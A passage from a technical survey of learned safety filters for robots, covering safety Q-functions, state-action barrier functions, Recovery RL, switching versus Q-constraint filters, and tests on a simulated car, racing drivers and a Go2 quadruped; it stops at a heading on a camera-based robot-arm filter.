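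One way to train the network is to label actions as safe or unsafe. The designer supplies a set of states that the system can stay in forever, draws states from it, and applies random actions to each for a short look-ahead time. An action is labeled safe if the system is still in the set afterwards. The loss penalizes accepting an unsafe action more than rejecting a safe one, ten times more in the pendulum experiment. For the car, with the true safe set and a look-ahead of half a second, the ideal inequality is u ≥ -0.14, where -0.14 is the value of u at which Q crosses zero.

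These labels do not require a gradient. Lavanakul and colleagues show the benefit on a jet-engine model whose computed safety value is zero throughout the safe set, so its gradient there provides no constraint. The learned hyperplanes closely matched ones fitted separately at each state. But the designer has to know the safe set beforehand, and finding it is most of the difficulty when the dynamics are unknown.

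The second training method avoids this requirement. A reinforcement learner proposes the coefficients, the system executes a random action that satisfies them, and the learner earns a reward for each step without a violation, with an optional bonus meant to discourage needless restriction. On a cart-pole, where the cart had to stay within 0.5 of the centre, filters trained this way led to far fewer violations than PPO-Lagrangian across three tasks, and the filters trained on labels led to none. But on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with 16 state variables here, violations were about as frequent as with PPO-Lagrangian. Lavanakul and colleagues observed that the task policy visited different states from those the filter was trained on. Kim and Kim, who used this second method as their baseline, object that maximizing survival time without a reachability value can make the filter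 too cautious.

### A barrier that is quadratic in the action

Quadratic inequalities can describe restrictions that a single linear one cannot, such as the brake pedal's permitted range, 4u(1 - u) ≥ 0.417.

He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, use this larger class. A state-action barrier function Q(x,u) comes with a set of states that contains no failures. At every state in the set, at least one action has Q ≥ 0, and every such action leads to a next state in the set. The safety Q-function from the first section meets this definition, but He and colleagues allow other functions too, and they restrict the network to the form

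Q(x,u) = q₁(x) + q₂(x)u - uᵀM(x)u,

where the matrix M has no negative eigenvalues. Q is then dome-shaped in the action, and finding the nearest permitted action is a convex problem with a quadratic constraint. The car's function, 0.125 + 0.875u - 0.125u², already has this form.

Such a function is sure to exist if the next state is linear in the action and the system, linearized around its resting point, is stabilizable, meaning that feedback can bring it back to rest. Near that point there is a barrier quadratic in the state, and substituting the next state makes it quadratic in the action. The guaranteed safe set may be very small. Other systems may not have such a function, although the pedal example shows that some do. The restricted form may also fit the true function badly, so He and colleagues add a margin by choosing a barrier for which some action always takes the system at least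 λ inside the boundary, as measured by the barrier. If the network's error never exceeds λ/2, the filter always has a permitted action and the system stays safe.

The test system was a pendulum between elastic walls, started from 551 states near the edge of the safe set. The results below are for a task policy that imitates a planning controller.

| Filter | Safe runs | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|
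| None | 63.5% | 0.02 ms |
| Barrier on the state only | 63.5% | 2.3 ms |
| Quadratic in the action | 70.1% | 1.0 ms |
| General network | 65.2% | 2.5 ms |
| Quadratic, with reserve | 100% | 0.9 ms |
| General network, with reserve | 96.9% | 2.1 ms |

The quadratic form cut computing time by more than half, but most of the gain in safety came from the reserve. According to He and colleagues, the general network with the reserve still sometimes failed because the solver did not always find the best action.

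They calculated the training values from a known model. In the later paper *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead learn the function from transitions, either by reinforcement learning or with the help of an expert controller that is safe from some starting states. But they use general networks, so the filter must solve a nonlinear program. A later section describes a shield that linearizes a general Q-function instead. Their error analysis covers the expert method but not reinforcement learning, because the undiscounted Bellman update is not a contraction and the error could grow without bound.

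### Training the solver itself

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* starts from a different QP. A predictive safety filter plans several actions ahead with a linear model, requires every predicted state to be safe and applies only the first action. Written as a QP over the planned actions y, its constraints are

Hy + Wx + d ≥ 0,

and the model enters only through H, W and d. The method treats these as trainable parameters. It runs a fixed number of solver iterations, typically ten, as if they were layers of a neural network, which is what "unrolled" means, and PPO adjusts the parameters. The reward penalizes violations and changes to the proposed action, and pays a bonus when the filter leaves the action almost untouched.

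On a cart-pole with heavy noise in the control signal, 85 percent of time steps violated a constraint without a filter. An ordinary neural network trained with PPO reduced this to 9.6 percent, and the learned QP reduced it to zero. The model-based predictive filter failed because its program became infeasible, but it was at a disadvantage because it used a linearized model while the simulated cart-pole was nonlinear. An unrolled solver, like the one in the learned QP, never reports infeasibility because it outputs an action after its last iteration whether or not the constraints can be met. The learned QP needed about 36 times fewer arithmetic operations per step than the predictive filter, but with no noise it changed the proposed actions more than the predictive filter did.

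The certificate in the paper's title is a test to run after training. It searches for a state in a chosen polyhedral set and a proposed action for which the filter's output would take the system out of the set at the next step. If a lower bound on the search problem rules this out, the system stays in the set forever. The test assumes linear dynamics x′ = Ax + Bu, so it does not cover the nonlinear cart-pole. It also uses the matrices A and B, so verification needs a model even though training does not. Finally, it assumes that the solver runs to convergence rather than stopping after ten iterations. The paper reports no computed certificate for any of its trained filters.

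## Recovery RL: switching to a learned fallback policy

A learned quadratic program searches for an action close to the proposal, so it needs a constraint with a simple form in u. A filter can avoid this search by training a fallback policy in advance. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward, and the fallback, called the recovery policy, is trained only to reduce the risk of failure. At every step, a critic estimates the risk of the task policy's proposal. If the estimate is no higher than a threshold, the robot executes the proposal. Otherwise it executes the recovery policy's action.

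### A critic that estimates risk

Thananjeyan and colleagues took their critic from *Learning to be Safe*, which presents a method named SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). The critic estimates a probability of failure, so here low values are safe. With c = 1 in a failure state and c = 0 elsewhere, the training target is

y = c + (1 - c) γ Q(x′,u′),

where u′ is an action that the current policy chooses at x′. If the current policy is certain to fail k steps from now, Q equals γ^k.

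SQRL chooses replacement actions from the task policy instead of a separate fallback policy. It samples several actions, discards those whose risk exceeds the threshold and picks from the rest, favouring those the policy rates as likely. If every sample is too risky, it takes the least risky one. The agent first trains where failures do little harm, then learns a new task with the critic in place. In simulation, a four-legged robot that learned to walk faster this way fell about 5 percent of the time, a third as often as one trained without the critic. In a navigation task with random disturbances, the agent detoured around two lava pits when the threshold was 0.05, while a threshold of 0.2 let it take the narrow bridge between them.

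SQRL can choose only among actions that its task policy is likely to propose, and in an emergency all of these may be unsafe. Recovery RL trains a fallback policy for that situation. The model-free version is a network trained by gradient descent on the critic's risk estimate to output the action with the lowest risk. The model-based version uses a learned dynamics model to plan several steps ahead and chooses the action sequence with the lowest total risk.

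The critic can't predict failures until it has been trained on some, so Thananjeyan and colleagues collect examples on purpose. For navigation, they place the agent at random positions and steer it into the nearest obstacle. They train the critic and the recovery policy on these transitions before the task policy starts to learn, and keep updating both afterwards. In one manipulation task, performance dropped sharply when they skipped this pretraining, but much less when they stopped the later updates. Pretraining on 1,000 transitions instead of the usual 20,000 also worked well in that task.

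The discount factor γ and the risk threshold determine how early the filter reacts. In a maze task, γ was 0.5 and the threshold was 0.15, so the filter rejects an action if a collision is certain in two steps (a risk of 0.25) but accepts it if the collision is certain in three (a risk of 0.125). The settings for the other tasks give three to eight steps of warning. A larger γ would give earlier warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if γ is too large, the critic assigns high risk to so many states that its estimates barely distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

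### Which action to store

When the filter replaces an action, Recovery RL trains the task policy on the action it proposed, paired with the reward and next state that actually followed. The critic and the recovery policy train on the executed action. Suppose the task policy for the car proposes u = -1 and the filter brakes fully, with u = 1. If the task policy's training record paired the outcome with u = 1, the policy would learn what braking does but not what follows when it proposes -1, so it might keep proposing it. Relabelling the outcome with the proposed action makes the filter part of the task policy's environment, in which proposing -1 makes the car brake. Without this relabelling, Recovery RL rarely completed the task.

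### Six simulations and a surgical robot

In three of the simulated tasks, a point moves across a plane among obstacles or walls. The fourth is a maze seen only through camera images. In the other two, a gripper must lift a red block out of a group without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more. In one of these, it must also avoid a moving arm. The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot. Guided by an overhead camera, the robot had to bring its tip within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles.

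| Task | Offline transitions | Of these, with a violation | Later violations with recovery already active (model-free / model-based) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | almost no violations |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | almost no violations |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% / 86% |
| Image maze | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% / 58% |
| Block extraction | 20,000 | 363 | 95% / 98% |
| Block extraction, moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% / 27% |
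| Surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% / not tested |

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of task successes to violations during training, after adding one to both counts. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in the simulations, over ten runs each, and 3 times on the robot, over three runs. The methods it beat included SQRL, which had the same offline data. Once violations are rare, avoiding even one more raises the ratio a lot, and in the task with the moving arm, another method completed more extractions than Recovery RL. In both block tasks, the model-free recovery policy did much worse than the model-based one. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for errors in the critic.

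The last column of the table separates violations the critic missed from those it detected but the recovery policy could not prevent. In the maze and the simpler block task, most violations were of the second kind. Some of these may also be due to the critic, because a warning that comes too late still counts as a failed recovery. On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic had missed all of them.

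Recovery RL did less well in an independent benchmark, *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). On a simulated car with a speed limit, it broke the limit in an average of 187 steps per episode, out of at most 500, while three methods that build the constraint into the task policy's training averaged between 5 and 8. Zhang and colleagues think errors in the risk critic are probably the main cause. But they left out the offline pretraining and let episodes continue after a violation, so the result is weak evidence about Recovery RL as Thananjeyan and colleagues designed it. It does show how much the method depends on a good critic from the start.

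### A reward that puts the threshold at zero

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, design a reward for which the correct threshold is known in advance. They train the critic by ordinary Q-learning, whose target is the reward plus γ times the highest Q at the next state. Each safe step earns a reward between 0 and 1 that increases with the distance from the failure set. A step into the failure set at time t carries a penalty of

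1 / (γ^t (1 - γ)).

The penalty grows with t to cancel the discounting, so a failure at any time subtracts 1/(1 - γ) from the return measured from the start of the episode. The rewards collected before the failure always add up to less than that, since even an endless series of rewards of 1 would add up to only 1/(1 - γ). The value of a state is therefore negative if failure is unavoidable and positive if the system can stay safe.

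With γ = 0.9, suppose the best behaviour earns a reward of 1 for ten steps and then fails. The discounted rewards add up to 6.5. A fixed penalty of 10 would shrink to 3.5 after discounting, giving the doomed state a value of +3. The growing penalty is still 10 after discounting, so the value is 6.5 - 10 = -3.5. The argument requires episodes of limited length, because the penalty would otherwise grow without bound, and it treats the time t as part of the state.

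The filter executes the proposed action if its Q exceeds the threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q. If there are only a few possible actions, it can compare them directly without a fallback network. Since this Q adds up distances over time, the replacement moves the system deep into the safe region even when a small correction would be enough.

In practice, a threshold of zero was not enough. Sue and colleagues simulated a car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a forbidden disc to reach its goal. A parameter search gave a threshold of 67.38, at which every episode was safe and the average return was 7.1. Two other methods that were always safe had average returns of 2.8 and -2.1. The unfiltered policy averaged 46.4 but was safe in fewer than 2 percent of episodes. The same filter also kept every episode safe when the policy chose actions at random.

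The hardware test used a silicone limb that bends when electric current heats coils of a shape-memory alloy. The coils cool only passively, so earlier commands continue to affect the limb, and Sue and colleagues considered an exact model unattainable. They trained a simulator on recordings of random movements, but its predictions were off by about 15 degrees, half of the 30-degree bend the filter was meant to allow. A critic trained in this simulator then filtered a fixed sequence of commands on the real limb, choosing among four actions. The limb stayed within 30 degrees, but only with a threshold of 90. If γ is 0.99, for example, no value can exceed 100, so a threshold of 90 accepts an action only if the limb can afterwards stay close to its safest position most of the time. Sue and colleagues describe the filter as very conservative. The limb's critic also received only angles and velocities,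 not the time t used in the argument for a zero threshold.

### What switching saves and what it costs

A switching filter evaluates the critic once, on the proposed action, and runs the fallback network if that action fails the test. It needs no gradient or solver, and it always has an action to output. The critic can depend on u in any way, so the brake pedal, whose effect is nonlinear, is no harder to handle than an acceleration command.

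*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) points out that the fallback does not account for the task. For the car at 2 m from the wall, a perfect filter could replace u = -1 with about -0.14, but a switching filter brakes fully, with u = 1. The next two sections give measured comparisons between switching and smaller corrections on a simulated quadruped and a robot arm.

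The filter also switches late. Suppose the task policy always proposes coasting, u = 0. The first proposal has Q = 0.125, so the filter accepts it. Half a second later, the car is 1.25 m from the wall at the same speed, and coasting is no longer safe, so the filter brakes fully until the car stops 12.5 cm from the wall. Braking at 0.6 m/s² from the beginning would have stopped it in the same place. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) also describes the switch as an abrupt intervention when a violation is imminent. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that a safe switch needs enough lead time for delays in sensing and switching. At 1.5 m/s, a delay of 0.1 s would carry the car another 15 cm, more than the 12.5 cm it had left.

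Errors in the critic matter most at the boundary, where they can change whether the filter accepts an action. The action u = -0.3 has a true Q of about -0.149. If the critic overestimates Q by 15 cm, the filter accepts this action, and after that even full braking can't prevent the collision. Far from the wall, the same error wouldn't change the filter's decision.

The usual remedy is a higher threshold. If the filter requires Q to be at least 0.2 m, it tolerates that error, but it also rejects every action below about u = 0.09 and replaces harmless coasting with full braking. The best threshold depends on the critic's errors, so designers tune it by trial, and each trial with too low a threshold risks a failure. *Learning to be Safe* therefore recommends tuning before the robot starts the real task. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) adapts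 the switching threshold while the system runs. After each step, the method compares the critic's prediction with a target computed from the observed next state, and it becomes more cautious when the two disagree. The target includes the critic's own value for the new state, so the comparison doesn't detect an error that affects both in the same way.

### Two policies that work against each other

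A rejected proposal does not change what the task policy wants to do next. Suppose the car's task policy proposes u = -1 at every step and the fallback always applies u = 1. From 2 m away, the car reaches a repeating cycle after two seconds:

| Distance (m) | Velocity (m/s) | Q of the proposal | Executed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | -0.5 | -0.625 | 1 (fallback) |
| 0.125 | 0 | -0.125 | 1 (fallback) |
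| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | -1 (task) |
| 0.375 | 0 | 0.125 | -1 (task) |

The car never hits the wall, but it rocks back and forth indefinitely at full power, which researchers call chattering. Even a perfect critic doesn't prevent chattering, because each switch is correct by itself. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) attributes it to a task controller that keeps driving the system back to the boundary. If the fallback held the car still once it had stopped, the result would be a deadlock, with the car 12.5 cm from the wall and the filter rejecting every proposal.

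Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observed the same conflict with a learned critic. Their simulated robot had to go around an obstacle between it and its target. The task policy drove toward the target, the recovery policy drove away from the obstacle, and the robot got stuck at the border between their zones, sometimes even after training had converged. To address this, they trained the task policy with an added reward that is large when the risk is high and the proposed action points in the same direction as the recovery action. In tests of the trained task policies without the filter, the added reward reduced the cost of violations from 8.0 to between 4.3 and 5.8, with slightly less task reward. During training, the average ratio of reward to cost rose only from 2.56 to about 2.67. They did not measure how often the robot got stuck, so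 the evidence for a safer task policy is stronger than the evidence for less chattering.

A designer can also change the rule for handing control back. The *Physical AI* survey lists such a rule among the requirements for safe switching. For example, the filter could keep the fallback in control until Q has risen well above the threshold at which the fallback took over. This makes switches less frequent but keeps the system away from its task for longer.

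### Training behind a perfect filter

If a task policy can learn how the filter responds, it can also learn to avoid needless interventions. In their 2025 paper, Oh and colleagues prove that training with a perfect filter then costs nothing in achievable performance. They compare two problems. In one, the learner may use only policies that never fail, and it looks for the one with the highest expected discounted reward. In the other, it may propose anything, and a perfect filter φ turns each proposal into a safe action. Write r for the reward, J(x) for the highest expected discounted reward from state x, and E for the average over possible next states. In the first problem,

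J(x) = max over safe u of { r(x,u) + γ E[J(x′)] }.

In the second,

J(x) = max over all u of { r(x,φ(x,u)) + γ E[J(x′)] },

where x′ is now the state that follows φ(x,u). A perfect filter outputs only safe actions, and it can output every safe action because it passes each one on unchanged. Both maxima therefore cover the same set of actions, and the two equations are the same. Since γ is below 1, that equation has only one bounded solution, so the best achievable reward is equal in both problems. A nearly optimal policy for the filtered problem is also nearly optimal among all safe policies, provided that the same filter remains in place when the robot is in use.

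In the car example, the task policy can get any action above -0.14 by proposing it. Proposing -1 produces full braking, which the policy could also have proposed directly. A fully trained policy therefore loses nothing from the crude replacement, and if chattering lowers the reward, the best policy avoids it. Recovery RL's relabelling has the same effect, because it trains the task policy on the filtered problem. Sue and colleagues instead train their task policy without the filter and add the filter afterwards, so that it works with any policy. They acknowledge that this independence can lead to deadlocks when the task and safety conflict strongly. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter during and after training, so that the task policy learns to avoid needless overrides.

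The theorem assumes a perfect filter, and a learned critic breaks this assumption in two ways. If it accepts an unsafe action, the system can leave the safe set, so training is no longer guaranteed to be safe. If it rejects a safe action, the task policy can't use that action. Training remains safe as long as the filter still outputs only safe actions, but the result is optimal only among the actions the filter can output. The loss may be small, as when the car must brake slightly instead of coasting, or the filter may rule out an entire route. Raising the threshold makes the critic accept fewer unsafe actions but reject more safe ones.

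The usual theory also assumes that the filter stays fixed. Recovery RL updates its critic and recovery policy while the task policy learns, so the filtered environment keeps changing, and Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not cover this. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after pretraining would satisfy the assumption, but they would then stop learning from new failures. Episodes must also start inside the safe set, which is hard to check if the critic is the only description of that set.

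Recovery RL also departs from the theorem by using a risk threshold above zero, whereas Oh and colleagues require the probability of failure to be exactly zero. That requirement cannot be met in Recovery RL's two simplest navigation tasks, where Gaussian noise disturbs the point. The noise is unbounded, so every state carries some tiny chance of a collision and the safe set is, strictly speaking, empty. The theorem also guarantees convergence only for learning algorithms that already converge on ordinary problems, and it does not bound the training time.

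Oh and colleagues tested how much these gaps matter on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of safe-learning tasks. The car had to reach a goal among pillars in one task and circle quickly inside a square wall in the other. They trained a safety critic and a fallback policy, then froze both while the task policy learned. A switching filter that relied on the critic's value, with thresholds chosen by a parameter sweep, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. Policies trained with this filter achieved returns at least as high as those trained without one. A second filter used the same fallback policy but simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check that the car could still stop after the proposed action. It allowed no violations in five training runs per task and led to the highest return on the circling task, but it needs a simulator that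 is accurate and fast enough to run at every step.

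## A simulated quadruped: the smallest change that satisfies a Q-constraint

A switching filter uses its critic only to accept or reject the proposed action. But the critic can score any other action, so a filter can also search for the acceptable action closest to the proposal. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a filter to assist human racing drivers. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, the 2026 paper with the pendulum comparison, extends the filter to systems with disturbances and tests it on a simulated four-legged robot.

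At every step, the filter looks for the action u that minimizes |u - u_task|² subject to the Q-constraint

Q(x,u) ≥ β(V(x)).

The designer chooses the function β, which increases with V and satisfies β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r for every r ≥ 0. The simplest choice is a fixed fraction, β(r) = κr with κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, one action may use up at most half of the remaining safety value.

### Why the exact filter always has a solution

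Suppose that V and Q are exact and the system is in the safe set, so V(x) ≥ 0. The fallback action u* is the action with the highest Q, and therefore

Q(x,u*) = V(x) ≥ β(V(x)).

So at least one action meets the constraint. Now take any action u that meets it. Since Q(x,u) is the smaller of g(x) and V(x′), it cannot exceed V(x′), and

V(x′) ≥ Q(x,u) ≥ β(V(x)) ≥ 0.

The next state is therefore also in the safe set. The same argument applies to each later state, so the filter always has a solution and the system never fails.

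This constraint is the discrete-time barrier condition with V as the barrier. In the safe set, the present margin g(x) is at least V(x), so it never falls below β(V(x)). The constraint Q(x,u) ≥ β(V(x)) therefore holds exactly when V(x′) ≥ β(V(x)), and the filter can enforce this condition without f or g.

Outside the safe set, the argument fails. If V(x) = -0.2 and κ = 0.5, the constraint requires a Q of at least -0.1, but no action has a Q above -0.2. The 2025 paper claims that a qualifying action exists at every state, but its proof uses κV ≤ V, which is false for negative V. The safety result still holds because it assumes the system starts in the safe set. A practical filter still needs a rule for states outside that set, and the obvious one is to run the fallback.

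*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* notes that the constraint also works with the value of a fixed policy. In the proof, that policy's action replaces u*.

### The car under three filters

For the car 2 m from the wall, V is 0.875 and the proposal u = -1 has a Q of -0.875. If the filter requires only Q ≥ 0, it outputs the action at which Q crosses zero, u = -0.140. If it requires Q ≥ V/2, it has to solve

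0.125 + 0.875u - 0.125u² = 0.4375,

which gives u = 0.378. With κ = 1, only full braking qualifies, which is the fallback's own action.

The difference between the filters is clearer over several steps. In the table, the task policy proposes u = -1 at every step, and each filter has an exact critic.

| Filter | Action at 0 s | At 0.5 s | At 1 s | At 1.5 s | V after 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
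| Switching to the fallback | 1 | 1 | -1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Nearest action with Q ≥ 0 | -0.14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Nearest action with Q ≥ V/2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.055 |

Requiring only Q ≥ 0 gives the smallest first correction, but it uses up the whole safety value in one step, and the car then has to brake fully until it stops just short of the wall. Requiring Q ≥ V/2 spreads out the braking and nearly removes the chattering that the switching filter causes. Once the car has almost stopped, its acceleration still alternates in sign but stays below a fifth of full power.

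### What the proof loses with networks

The first half of the proof can still hold when networks replace V and Q. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on tasks such as jumping a gap, calculates V(x) as the critic's score for the fallback network's action. Without disturbances, this definition ensures that the fallback meets the learned inequality whenever the learned V is at least zero, even if the fallback is a bad policy.

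The second half relied on two properties of the exact functions, that Q(x,u) never exceeds V(x′) and that a state with V ≥ 0 is never a failure state. Training moves the networks toward both properties but guarantees neither, so the fallback can pass the test and still lead to failure.

Suppose the car's critic overestimates every value by 15 cm, and the filter requires Q ≥ V/2. With the same task policy, the true V falls from 0.875 to 0.363, then to 0.106 and, after 1.5 s, to -0.022. The car can no longer stop before the wall, but the critic assigns 0.128 to both the state and the fallback. This is twice what the constraint requires, so the filter still has a solution and gives no warning of the collision.

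A larger κ only delays this, because for any κ below 1, a task policy that keeps pushing can still drive the true value toward -0.15 m. As with a switching filter, the remedy is to subtract a buffer at least as large as the error from every value, which requires knowing roughly how large the error is.

Researchers can measure a safety critic's errors on small systems by comparing the critic with a value computed on a grid. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* does this for a simulated race car with five state variables. The critic that received the car's position in fixed coordinates classified unsafe states as safe at a rate of 1.45 percent, compared with 0.22 percent for the critic that received the position relative to the track. Both also rejected safe states at a rate of nearly 6 percent. These errors rarely mattered in this case, since 99 and 100 percent of the test runs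 with a Q-constraint filter, respectively, ended without a collision. This check isn't available for a quadruped with 36 state variables, because no such grid exists.

### Racing drivers and the search for an action

Oh et al. tested the first version of the filter in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, without using the simulator's equations. The critic received 133 numbers describing the car, the track and the nearest opponent. Training took more than three weeks, mainly because the simulator runs only in real time. Then 83 people drove with this filter, with a switching filter that used the same critic, or with no filter.

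The Q-constraint filter kept the rate of failures (collisions and leaving the track) close to zero, significantly below that of unassisted drivers. It intervened during 30.3 percent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 percent for the switching filter, but changed the drivers' inputs less on average (0.184 compared with 0.305). Drivers reported more control and a smoother ride than with the switching filter, but the two filters' failure rates did not differ significantly.

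The filter's κ of 0.7 is less strict than it sounds, because at 30 decisions a second it allows V to lose 97 percent of its value within a third of a second. A value of κ therefore means little unless the step length is known. In a separate test with a computer driver, raising κ made the ride smoother but changed the driver's inputs more.

Because a learned Q need not be concave in the action, a solver can get stuck before it finds the nearest acceptable action. Oh and colleagues instead draw 2,000 candidates on the straight line between the driver's action and the fallback's, score them all on a GPU and choose the acceptable one closest to the driver's. They also tried sampling the whole space of steering, throttle and brake inputs, but the results were not safe enough.

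The likely reason is that, among thousands of candidates close to an unsafe proposal, the critic scores a few much too high, and a filter searching for the nearest acceptable action picks one of those. The line limits the choice to mixtures of the driver's action with one from a policy trained to be safe.

However, the filter may change the action more than necessary. Suppose the driver neither steers nor brakes, the fallback would do both at full strength, and safety only requires half braking. The smallest correction is to brake at 0.5 without steering, but the nearest acceptable action on the line between the driver's action and the fallback also steers at 0.5. The car in the table has only one control, so using the line doesn't make its correction larger.

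For the quadruped, the 2026 paper gives the same minimization but doesn't explain how the filter solved it at runtime, and neither does *Winning a Won Game*. The robot has twelve controls, and testing just ten values of each would mean a trillion combinations, so the filter must have used some shortcut. The omission matters because the racing study shows that the choice of shortcut affects safety.

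### Adding an opponent

A robot that someone pushes needs a value that accounts for the push. Write d for the disturbance and let x′ be the next state after both u and d. The robust Q-function is

Q(x,u,d) = min{ g(x), V(x′) }, with V(x) = max over u of min over d of Q(x,u,d).

The order of the maximum and minimum means that the disturbance can react to the action. The constraint becomes

min over d of Q(x,u,d) ≥ β(V(x)),

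and the proof carries over, since an action that meets the constraint keeps V(x′) at or above zero for every permitted d.

Suppose a gust can change the car's acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction. In the worst case, it always pushes the car toward the wall, so full braking slows the car at only 0.8 m/s² and V drops from 0.875 to 0.594. The smallest action with Q ≥ V/2 rises from 0.378 to 0.657, and the smallest with Q ≥ 0 rises from -0.140 to 0.350, so coasting no longer satisfies even the weaker constraint.

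Oh and colleagues learn these functions by training three networks together: a critic, a fallback and a disturbance network. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2023) had used this approach to make learned safety policies robust. The critic and fallback learn much as they do without disturbances. The disturbance network takes each action as input and learns to choose the push that most lowers the critic's score. Following *MAGICS* (2024), it updates faster than the fallback so that it can keep up with the fallback's changes. On a real Go2, the same type of robot as in the simulation below, a value-based filter trained with *MAGICS* kept the robot upright for 25 s while a person pulled on it with a peak force above 120 N.

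At runtime, the filter would have to search for the worst push separately for every candidate action. The disturbance network replaces that inner search with one evaluation. But it has learned to attack the fallback policy, and the filter's output is usually some other action. Oh and colleagues therefore freeze the critic and train the disturbance network further, on states and actions from many different controllers saved during several training runs. The filter then checks

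Q(x,u,d̃(x,u)) ≥ β(V(x)),

where d̃ is the network's push.

This replacement can only make the check less strict, because the score under any push is at least as high as the score under the worst one. If the network misses the worst push, the filter can accept an action that the worst push would make unsafe. Oh and colleagues prove that if no small change to the network's parameters would lower the critic's score, an action that passes the check also passes it for every disturbance network with nearby parameters.

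That guarantee is only local, because gradient descent can stop at a minimum that isn't the lowest. Suppose the critic gives an action a score of 0.3 under a push from the left and -0.1 under a push from the right, with higher scores in between. If the network settles on the left push, no small change to the push lowers the score. With a constraint of at least 0.2, the filter then accepts the action, even though the critic rates it as unsafe under the right push. The guarantee also covers only the critic's scores. If the critic is wrong about how the robot responds to a push, finding the push with the lowest score doesn't correct the error.

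*Winning a Won Game* also retrains the disturbance network but still takes V from the original one, so the fallback no longer passes by definition. If the retrained network produces a worse push against the fallback, the fallback's score drops below V. It may still pass, because β(V) is usually smaller than V.

### Fifty trials on the quadruped

The test robot is the Unitree Go2, a commercial quadruped, simulated in the physics program MuJoCo. Its state has 36 dimensions, covering the position and motion of the torso and the twelve joints. An action changes each joint's target position by at most 0.5. The opponent may apply a force of up to 50 N to any point of the torso in any direction. A trial fails if any monitored corner of the torso comes within 10 cm of the ground. The task policy steers the robot across the map without accounting for the pushes.

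The robot stayed safe in 16 percent of trials with no filter and in 38 percent with a switching filter whose fallback was trained against an adversary. The switching filter alternated so often between the task policy and the fallback that the robot made no meaningful progress. With the Q-constraint filter, the robot stayed safe in all 50 of its trials and walked forward steadily. At most steps, this filter also changed the task policy's actions less than the switching filter did.

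Oh and colleagues attribute the switching filter's poor result to errors in the critic combined with late intervention. This explanation fits the car in the table, where the constraint Q ≥ V/2 makes the car start braking while it still has room for error. But a designer can also make a switching filter intervene earlier by raising its threshold. The experiment compared only one switching filter with the Q-constraint, so it does not separate the benefit of a smaller correction from that of an earlier one.

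If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of seeing no failure in 50 independent trials is (1 - ε)^50. This falls to 5 percent at ε = 0.058, so 50 safe trials rule out only failure rates above about 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence. That bound is still far below the switching filter's failure rate, so the difference between the two filters is not due to chance. Showing a rate below 1 percent at the same confidence would take 299 trials without a failure. Simulation makes much larger tests possible, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* checked the learned critics of a more detailed race car from a million starting states.

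The bound also applies only to the opponent used in the test, a learned disturbance network. All three methods faced this network, but the Q-constraint filter also uses it in its own check, so it could predict the push that would follow each candidate action. Pushes from a person, a gust of wind, or an adversary trained against the finished filter would be less predictable. Oh and colleagues calculated the worst push separately for each filter on the pendulum, but that calculation is infeasible for the quadruped, which has 36 state variables.

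### A harder task for the same robot

*Winning a Won Game* includes a larger test of the robust Q-constraint filter, this time as a baseline. The simulated Go2 had to cross a 25 cm gap while a learned opponent pushed it with up to 30 N. Failure now also included tilting too far and hitting anything too hard with a part other than the feet. The filter kept the robot safe in 85.6 percent of 1,000 episodes (95 percent confidence interval 83.3 to 87.6). The filter's perfect record in the earlier 50 trials did not carry over to this harder task, even with weaker pushes. The two results are compatible because the terrain, the definition of failure and the trained networks were all different.

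The robot crossed the gap in only 0.8 percent of those episodes. The task policy could walk but not jump, and the safe action nearest to a walking step is usually another small step or a stop. In simulated races without disturbances, a car with the same kind of filter completed 98.2 percent of races without a collision but averaged only one successful overtake per race, because it stayed behind a slower opponent.

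Oh and colleagues address this by changing what the critic measures. One critic scores whether the robot can still reach the far side safely, and a second takes over once the robot can stay there safely. The filter turned the walking commands into a jump, and the robot crossed, landed and stayed safe in 86.9 percent of the episodes. A real Go2 also jumped the gap and landed safely with this filter. The car averaged 9.6 overtakes per race, and 98.0 percent of races were free of collisions.

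## LatentCBF: choosing among sampled actions for a robot arm

The quadruped's filter received the position and motion of every joint, and its designers could define failure by a distance from the ground. But when a robot arm lifts an open bag of candy, no short list of numbers describes the soft bag's shape, and no formula gives how close the candy is to falling out. Nakamura and colleagues, who showed that a classifier can make a critic flat, built LatentCBF for tasks like this. It enforces nearly the same Q-constraint as the quadruped's filter, but it works from camera images and finds the replacement action by scoring thousands of candidates.

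### A bag seen through two cameras

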